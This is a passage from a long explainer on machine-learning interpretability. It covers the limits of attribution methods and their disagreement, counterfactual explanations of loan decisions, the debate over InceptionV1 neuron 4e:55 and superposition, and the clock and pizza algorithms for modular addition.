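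A model with one continuous input shows how the proof works. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. Any complete method must then give the input a score of f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between. One model rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. The input scores 1 in both, but raising it slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and, if the line continues, decreases the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both, because its shape far from the applicant can always be adjusted to produce the required total.

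Suppose somebody uses the attributions to decide whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower her score. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a "lower" model, and specificity is the probability of correctly passing a "raise" model, each taken for the model where the rule does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to identify "lower" models correctly 90% of the time, its guaranteed accuracy on "raise" models can therefore be no higher than 10%. Random guessing that ignores the model can do equally well. The same limit applies to determining whether the output depends on an input at all. A score of zero does not show that an input has no effect, as the blank heatmap for the exclusive-or network illustrated. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero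 that inputs had no effect.

This is a worst-case result, but experiments suggest that the problem is common in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals, and compared what the attributions implied with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data but still often failed, and no method did much better than chance on images. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tabular data are simpler and closer to linear models, for which all these methods give the right answer.

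The theorem leaves a good deal possible. For a small enough change to one input, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds. For larger changes, anyone with access to the model can change the input and run it again. In the refusal example this takes a single run. For a continuous input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random tries are needed. If the model's output can't change faster than L times the input, the input varies over a range δ, and a change of ε in the output is big enough to matter, then n tries detect the dependence with probability

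1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries are enough for 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs, though. For ten pixels of a watermark it takes roughly 20,000 runs to get above 90%, which is feasible for a company with its own model and impossible for an applicant with a letter of refusal.

Another approach is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves its own impossibility result, which it presents as bleaker because it applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It then shows that scores for groups can succeed where scores for single inputs fail. In the refusal example, this would mean reporting 20 points for the late payment, 10 for the address history and another 20 for having both. Those three numbers describe the reinforcing model completely. But twenty inputs have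 more than a million possible groups, so somebody has to choose which few to report.

### Several explanations for one decision

A company that uses several methods to explain the same prediction will often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of them, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan refusal, one showing a bankruptcy as a factor towards refusal and the other showing it as a factor against.

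The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and two variants of it. On a network that rated 4,937 criminal defendants using seven inputs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally greater for 1,000 German loan applicants, each described by twenty inputs. It was greater still for a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words.

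LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of a photograph, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, barely agreed when they scored single pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the refusal example, LIME's 40 points and the Shapley value of 30 are correct answers to different questions. But people rarely choose between methods by asking which question they want answered. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, from universities and companies, and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted the person's intuition better. Relying on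 intuition is risky because a data scientist who expects prior convictions to matter will prefer the explanation that puts them at the top, even if the network depends on something else. Among the 14 participants who met such conflicts in their own work, half had personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. A company would then have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, and the training may help if it also makes the model simpler. But agreement alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Every complete and linear method gives the same scores to the rising model and the rising-then-falling one, so these methods would agree with each other while missing the difference between the two models.

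### Saying what would have changed the outcome

Wachter and colleagues had already suggested a different kind of explanation, which they call a counterfactual explanation. The company tells the applicant what would have had to be different to change the decision, rather than dividing up the score. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan and is told that she would have received it if she had earned £45,000. For the refused phone contract, "without the late payment, your score would have been 10" is true of the reinforcing model and false of the additive one, so it distinguishes the two models, which the Shapley values could not do.

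A program can find counterfactuals with much the same procedure that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the applicant's data x instead. It looks for a nearby x′ with the desired output y′ by making this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target, and the program raises λ until the miss is small enough. The second part, d, penalises distance from the real applicant. Wachter and colleagues calculate d by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies from person to person, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

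They tested the method on a small network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. Each explanation was a single sentence, such as that one student would have had an average prediction if their exam score had been 34.0. For two black students, the explanation also included the condition that they be white, which showed that the network used race. The explanations depend heavily on how distance is measured. With ordinary squared distance, and race limited to its two real values, the program gave one student a target grade average of 8.4, although the five students in the example had averages between 2.4 and 3.7.

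Anyone who can run the model can check these sentences exactly by entering the changed data and looking at the output, which is true of few explanations of networks. But each sentence covers only one alternative for one person, and that can be misleading, as the example of the law students shows. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because another change may have been closer. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because the closest one may involve something they can't change.

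The method also treats the inputs as independent. A counterfactual might include a £15,000 rise in an applicant's income without accounting for the fact that a new job would shorten her employment history, which could count against her. For photographs, the smallest change that alters the model's answer is often noise too faint to see, so the counterfactual is exact but useless as an explanation. A credit model avoids this second problem because it has few inputs and their meanings are clear.

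The Court of Justice made a similar suggestion in CK's case, that a company could explain a score by saying how much it would have changed with different data. CK could not have checked such a statement herself, because she had no access to the model. A court that obtained the model under the trade-secret procedure could check the statement by rerunning the calculation with the different data, without understanding the formula.

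## A neuron that fires for cats and cars

To explain how a neural network computes an answer, we must first find out what its neurons respond to. They don't come with names, unlike the inputs to a credit score, such as income and late payments. For years, the best-known neuron that seemed impossible to explain was number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a network Google built in 2014 to recognise objects in photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that this neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They added that the cause was "not some subtle shared feature". In October 2026, Cammarata wrote that cats and cars do share a feature, a V shape.

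If he is right, two words can explain a neuron that researchers had cited as a confusing mixture, and many other neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers thought. To judge that, it helps to know how people interpret neurons.

### Three ways to read a neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run thousands of photographs through the network, record how active the neuron is for each one, and look at the photographs with the highest activations. These also reveal whether it responds to a second kind of thing, such as cars as well as cats. But some things often appear together in photographs. If the top ten all show a dog on a lawn, the neuron may be detecting dogs, fur or grass.

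Another way is to synthesise an image. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes each pixel x_i a little in the direction that raises the neuron's activation a:

x_i ← x_i + η · ∂a/∂x_i

Here η is a small step size, and the weights stay fixed, as in the search for counterfactuals. Everything in the resulting picture is there because it made the neuron more active, whereas a photograph may also contain things that don't affect the neuron. The pictures for 4e:55 contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such pictures can still mislead, because networks process them largely along different paths from natural images, and someone with access to a network can tamper with it so that the pictures show something else.

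The third way uses the weights. If we already know what the neurons in the previous layer detect, the incoming weights show which of those features the neuron combines. The outgoing weights show which later neurons use its output.

Some neurons make sense only after long study. Olah and colleagues were at first baffled by a family of neurons in the early layers that respond when one side of a patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons turned out to help find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. So a neuron that seems incoherent may be one that nobody has described properly yet.

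### From wheels and windows to a car

*Zoom In* follows the weights into a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars. In the layer before it, separate neurons detect car windows, wheels and car bodies. A small grid of weights connects each of these neurons to the car neuron, with one weight for each relative position, so a wheel can count towards "car" in one place and against it in another. The car neuron responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

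Suppose, using made-up weights, that windows add 1 at the top and subtract 1 at the bottom, wheels do the reverse, and a car body adds 1 anywhere. An upright car scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An upside-down car scores −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. "A car body with windows above and wheels below" therefore describes the mechanism, whereas a collection of car photographs would show only a correlation. The description also gives a testable prediction that the neuron will ignore an upside-down car.

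Another circuit in InceptionV1 joins things that look different. Over three layers, it detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored paths, each of which suppresses the other. A later neuron responds to a head on either path. Switching off a neuron for right-facing heads and necks makes the network misclassify animals that face right. The later neuron has two triggers, but it is still readable because "a dog's head, facing either way" covers both. Neuron 4e:55 is harder to describe because its triggers seem unrelated.

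These circuits are tiny parts of the network, and Olah and colleagues accept that a statement about one covers much less than a statement about the whole model's behaviour. They hope that, with enough effort, people could break statements about the model's behaviour down into statements about circuits.

### Hand-built curves and a pan with noodles

The most carefully tested neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They form a family in layer 3b, and each responds to curves with about a 60-pixel radius at its own angle. *Curve Detectors* explains that they were chosen because they are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that nearly everyone accepts, and because artificial curves are easy to draw.

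Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for the label "curve". Besides looking at photographs, synthesised images and incoming weights, they drew curves with different angles, bends and backgrounds. The neurons fired only near the expected angle and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. Later neurons that use the curve detectors detect curved shapes, such as circles and spirals.

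The seventh test was to rebuild the neurons without training. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, following their own account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. Its artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because they could not have chosen the weights from a vague account. But the comparison used drawn curves, so it could miss a rare second trigger that occurs only in photographs. Olah and colleagues concede that their evidence doesn't fully exclude one. Curves are also an easy case, since they are familiar shapes and need only a few layers of processing, whereas 4e:55 is much deeper in the network.

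Activation atlases, which Shan Carter and colleagues at OpenAI and Google introduced in 2019, provided a test of what the deeper layers respond to. To map a whole layer, a program collects its activations for a million images, places similar patterns next to each other and synthesises a picture for each region of the map. In an atlas comparing frying pans with woks, noodles appeared among the things that counted towards "wok". The researchers then added noodles to the corner of a frying-pan image, which fooled the model 45% of the time.

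The noodles are a shortcut, much like the metal tokens in the chest X-rays. Here, though, the researchers found the shortcut by looking at the network's activations. Their prediction about altered pictures was right in nearly half the cases. It failed in the rest, so noodles alone are not always enough to determine the network's answer.

### Deleting the readable neurons

A neuron can have an accurate label and still matter little to a network's performance. Google DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from trained networks, singly and in groups, and measured how much performance fell. Neurons with an obvious meaning, such as those that respond only to cats, were no more important than neurons whose activity made no sense. Meta AI (2020) suggested that studying readable neurons may be like studying a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel the car.

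Overall performance can hide the effect of removing a neuron. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, failing on every example of one class lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. More specific measures can reveal large effects. In *What One Neuron Knows*, removing a single neuron associated with trees from an image-generating network reduced the number of trees it generated by 53.3%.

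DeepMind's finding still matters for explanation because it means the confusing neurons contributed as much as the readable ones. Someone who described only the neurons with obvious meanings would leave out much of what the network does. A complete explanation requires working out what the confusing neurons do, however many readable ones have been described.

### Six features in four neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. Such neurons are even harder to interpret when they connect to each other. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can consider them separately.

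Olah and colleagues suggested that this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons, which they called superposition. For example, a made-up network with four neurons, A to D, could represent six features by giving each feature its own pair of neurons.

| Feature in the image | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
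| Piano | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron in the next layer can recover the cat by calculating

ReLU(A + B − 1)

For an image with only a cat face, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The matching formula for a car front, ReLU(A + C − 1), gives 0, and so do the other four. Four neurons can therefore represent six features unambiguously, as long as only one appears at a time. If the image shows a cat and a boot, all four neurons are at 1, and the next layer computes 1 for all six features. The arrangement is therefore useful when features rarely occur together. With 1,000 neurons there are 499,500 pairs, so a network could represent many more features than it has neurons.

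Networks can use finer codes than pairs. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a code in which two neurons represent five concepts by activating at different levels. For example, neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at 0 might mean "dog", and A at 1 with B at 0.5 might mean "apple". This code has the same weakness, because two concepts present at once can look like a third.

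Anyone reading neuron A by its strongest examples would find cats, cars and pianos, but no common concept that explains the grouping. They share a neuron only because each had to be assigned somewhere in the code, which would work equally well if the piano and the boot swapped pairs. This is why superposition was so discouraging, and why many researchers turned from studying neurons directly to using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a longer list of features.

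*Zoom In* used a car circuit in InceptionV1 as evidence. The network has a clean car neuron in layer 4c, but in the next layer the car feature appeared to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had just separated cars from dogs, Olah and colleagues reasoned that the two could not be hard to separate, and that the network probably mixed them to save neurons.

But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron is not enough to show superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, and that activations can be negative. A cat adds 1 to both neurons. A car adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The first neuron then responds to both cats and cars, but half the sum of the activations recovers the cat feature and half the difference recovers the car feature, even when both are present. The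 features are spread across the neurons, but this is not superposition because there are no more features than neurons. There is also no superposition if a neuron responds to cats and cars because of a feature they share.

### The V shape

Cammarata now thinks this last possibility is the right one for 4e:55. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he wrote that the best-known examples of superposition in vision models are errors, including the ones he helped publish. He wrote the essay at Goodfire, an AI startup, and labels it "a working hypothesis". In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times, wondering for a few seconds what one thing they might all show, and finding the V obvious almost at once.

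IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also excite the neuron, while rounded shapes inhibit it. The corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train excite it too, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Cammarata counts more than a hundred such "pose neurons" in InceptionV1, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

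He also rejects the earlier reading of the car circuit. If the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it, as ReLU(A + C − 1) does in the example with four neurons. Cammarata says that nothing in InceptionV1 uses that combination. The group never showed another circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other published example. His argument about the car circuit is stronger than the one about the V shape because it concerns weights that anyone can inspect. But it undermines only one piece of evidence for superposition and can't show that superposition never occurs.

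Instead, he proposes what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains related meanings during training, which can lead to further ones. In his example, a language model neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" later responded to "diy" and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary mixture.

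The late layers of the original InceptionV1 were hard to interpret, and he found almost no interpretable neurons in the last one. He blames flaws in the network's design, which made the late layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made them look less interpretable than they were. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, with ordinary modern improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easily interpretable.

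He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If neurons combine unrelated features because a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own, the smallest networks should mix features the most. Cammarata reports that they had coarser concepts instead, such as one car neuron covering many kinds of car, which a larger network divides among several neurons. This is evidence against superposition in these networks, if the neurons are as readable as he says. The figure for the last layer still needs some caution, because that layer feeds directly into the class scores, so a readable neuron there may correspond to little more than a class or a group of similar classes. A high percentage would be more surprising in the middle of the network, where he says only that the model is broadly legible.

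### When a label fits anything

Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The South African experts consulted for *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026) call the findings unverified. Goodfire has since published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), and Shone and Dunlap followed with their own experiments in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Both papers study language models rather than InceptionV1.

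Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata's standard is generous: even if a neuron has two or three meanings, he would group them together because he thinks the network treats them as similar. By that standard, 4e:55 could have counted as readable in 2020, with the label "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts". The percentage of neurons that count as readable therefore depends heavily on who decides whether a neuron's meanings belong together, and how.

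A related problem with the V shape is that photographs are full of Vs. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 image patches make a neuron fire strongly and that all 20 contain a V. If 500 of the 1,000 patches contain a V, a patch with a V has only a 4% chance of making the neuron fire strongly, compared with 2% for a patch chosen at random. Now suppose that 30 patches show a cat's face or a car's front and that 18 of these make the neuron fire strongly. This clumsier label misses two of the 20 strong examples, but 60% of the patches that fit it make the neuron fire strongly. A label therefore has to be tested on patches that fit it, as well as on patches that excite the neuron.

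Cammarata's reading does exclude some things. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron doesn't fire for a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. The snail is a fair test, because nobody would call its shell pointed. The dobermann is a less convincing one, because it has a tapering muzzle and often pointed ears. If the neuron had fired for it, a supporter of the V reading could easily have counted that as a success. Morcos and Leavitt had warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that relying on intuition about single neurons risks "illusory progress", and counting either result as a success is how that can happen. The remedy is to define what counts as a V before looking at the activations.

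The curve detectors offer a model for doing that. Somebody could draw Vs on plain backgrounds, vary the angle from a narrow wedge to an almost straight line, and see whether the neuron's activation peaks at some angle and falls on both sides. Cars with rounded fronts would make a good comparison, because the old label predicts a strong response to them and the new one doesn't. Cat legs would too, because *Zoom In* reported them as a trigger and they aren't obviously V-shaped. The best evidence would be a hand-built V detector that responds to photographs as 4e:55 does.

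It is less clear what the essay now predicts. HeadTopics reports that a revision of 30 October says the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. This could mean that any clear V excites the neuron, in which case the drawings should excite it too. It could also mean that the neuron detects cats and cars, and that their similar outline explains why one neuron came to detect both. In that case, the drawings might fail to excite it without refuting the essay. The pool table and the bullet train favour the first reading, but only if they excite the neuron about as much as a cat does.

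Researchers could test the weaker version by training the original InceptionV1 ten times, starting from different random numbers each time, and checking which features share a neuron with cats. If the packing is arbitrary, those features should change between runs, perhaps from cars to pianos. Cats should keep sharing neurons with cars, foxes and other pointed things if their outline is the reason they are grouped. Recursive generalization needs a similar check, because a determined person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. It becomes testable when it predicts the order in which things appear during training, such as "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

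Nanda also worries that, even if every label were right, it would be hard to guarantee that a description of a neuron is complete, since the neuron may play a different part in combination with others. 4e:55 is a modest example. InceptionV1 has to tell cats from cars. If the new reading is correct, 4e:55 responds to a V in both, so the network must use other neurons to distinguish them. An explanation of how it recognises a cat would then have to include those neurons and the weights that combine them.

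## A small network that adds numbers modulo 113

Labels for an image network's neurons are hard to judge partly because nobody can say exactly what counts as a V or a cat. Arithmetic avoids this problem because it is exactly defined. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, then translated almost everything it had learned into a formula.

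Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. A sum that goes past 112 starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

The network is a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the type of network used in language models. Its input is three tokens, which are the numbers a and b and an equals sign. Each number has its own list of 128 learned values, called an embedding. Attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens, brings information about a and b to the equals sign. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result. The network then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score. It has about 227,000 weights and biases, calculated from the sizes given in the paper.

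Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking. The network couldn't have memorised answers to pairs it hadn't been trained on, so its weights had to contain a general method.

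### Adding with angles

The method places the numbers around a circle. Number a gets the angle w·a, where

w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, about 3.2° apart. With k = 14, they are about 44.6° apart.

The embeddings store each angle as a cosine and a sine. The network then finds the angle of the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

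cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Going past 112 needs no extra step, because an angle that passes 360° is already back at the start. Finally, the network compares the sum with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, so the network can store them in its weights. The result reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The network does this at five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the results.

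For 100 + 50 and the candidate 37, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at any frequency, so each frequency contributes 1. For the candidate 38, a + b − c is 112, so a frequency of 1 contributes cos(2π·112/113) = 0.998. With that frequency alone, the right answer would lead by less than 0.002, and a small inaccuracy anywhere in the network could reverse the order. The lead is much larger with all five frequencies combined. The table counts them equally, although the real network gives them somewhat different weights.

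| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total (before rounding) | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone would easily separate 37 from 38, but it would barely separate 37 from 45. Eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full circle, so 45 lies next to 37 on that circle and scores 0.998. Every frequency has two near misses like this, but they are different answers for each frequency. When the five scores are added, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 21 and 53, which both get 2.59.

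A network needs surprisingly few frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that if a network adds m random frequencies modulo n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, this means five random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of a lead above 0.85. The five in the table have a lead of 2.41. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, a much larger modulus requires only a few more frequencies.

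### Checking the formula against the network

The first evidence came from the weights. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength in the embeddings. The later parts of the network used five of these. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of their total size left over. Of the 512 neurons, 433 had activations that mostly followed a single frequency.

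The researchers then compared the formula with the network's outputs. The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 possible input pairs, or about 1.44 million scores in total. A sum of five cosines, each multiplied by a fitted constant, accounted for 95% of the variance in these scores. The explanation is therefore a one-line trigonometric formula with ten numbers.

Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So the 5% of the variance that the formula misses seems to be mostly noise that makes the network slightly worse at adding. But the formula is still an imperfect description of the network, and someone who wanted to predict the network's rare errors would need that 5%.

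Ablation supported the formula. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. So the network had no second mechanism that could find the right answers without these patterns.

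The formula also helped to explain the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured how well half-trained versions of the network did with and without the five frequencies. They found that the method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. The jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the neuron layer's output has the right form, but didn't show how ReLU neurons produce it, given that they can't multiply two inputs directly. According to the paper's subtitle, these neurons compute numerical integration, which means approximating a continuous total by adding up many small pieces.

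### The clock and the pizza

Another network can add just as accurately in a different way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method described above the "clock" algorithm and compares two kinds of transformer that add modulo 59. The first has ordinary attention, which can multiply information about one number by information about the other. The second has constant attention, which just adds the two embeddings.

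An ordinary clock face can illustrate how the second network adds without multiplying. For 10 + 3, the clock algorithm adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between 10 and 3, which lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the answer. The midpoint for 6 + 7, which also makes 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the line through the centre that joins these two directions, so the network only needs to find which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

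The weakness is that 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums are different. The pizza algorithm's score for a candidate c has an extra factor that shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited their constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

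With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores and the clock formula about 75%, so a formula for the wrong algorithm can explain most of a network's output. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, relative to how much it varies overall. This ratio should be low for the pizza algorithm, because distance determines much of the score. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

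They then varied the strength of attention gradually. Weak attention usually produced pizzas and strong attention clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary that depended on the network's width. But among networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer had embeddings that met the researchers' strict standard for a circle, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. So although the clock explains one network very well, it would be a poor guess about how another network adds.

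### Whether one description covers both

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of the same method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem finds a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder allows several candidates, and only one fits both. The network can't split 113 into smaller factors, because 113 is prime. But each frequency still narrows down the candidates, because it gives high scores only to answers close to the right one on its circle. Frequency 14 leaves 37, 45, 29 and a few others, and the other frequencies eliminate all but 37.

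This description fits the one- to four-layer networks that the group tested, with both prime and composite moduli. It covers more networks than the clock formula because it leaves out how each network combines a and b, but it also predicts less. For instance, we can't use it to predict that a pizza network limited to one circle will fail on numbers that are opposite each other.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise in practice. Across hundreds of trained networks, they examined the shape formed by the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency, rather than studying each neuron separately. These inputs should form a circle in a clock and a filled disc in a pizza. They found a disc in networks with ordinary attention as well as those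 with constant attention, and also in a clock network downloaded from Zhong's collection.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) complicates this with networks that add modulo 31, in which the right answer's score hardly depends on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong's ratio for these networks is between 0.976 and 0.990, even more clock-like than the original clock. This doesn't prove that they multiply as a clock does, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found uniform responses in networks that receive the two numbers through separate inputs and form a different shape, a torus. Zhong's ratio also describes the scores at the end of the network, while the disc appears in the first layer of neurons, so a network could start with a disc and correct most of the unevenness later.

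Other researchers have found the same features in other networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a Fourier method in a network that reads its inputs one after another, and confirms it by changing the weights. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the idea to multiplication. Modulo 7, the numbers 1 to 6 are all powers of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in a multiplication network with the numbers in their usual order, and reported that it used all the frequencies, with no clear pattern. The pattern is much easier to find when the numbers are arranged by exponent, so weights that look like noise may have a pattern that is visible in a different order.

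### Proof length as a test of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test an explanation by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it allows. Running all 12,769 input pairs proves how accurate the addition network is, but takes no understanding. Someone who knows how a network works should be able to skip most of the cases. *Modular addition without black-boxes* similarly criticizes Zhong's account of the neuron layer for relying on going through every input and so compressing nothing.

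Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers on a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single attention step and no neuron layer, and started from different random weights. On average the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much as 37.

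The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which use different amounts of this knowledge. Each strategy calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the researchers have to assume that this part lowers accuracy as much as possible. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

| What the proof uses | Approximate calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
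|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding uneven parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A simplified path with a crude limit on its errors | 2 million | 0.0003% |

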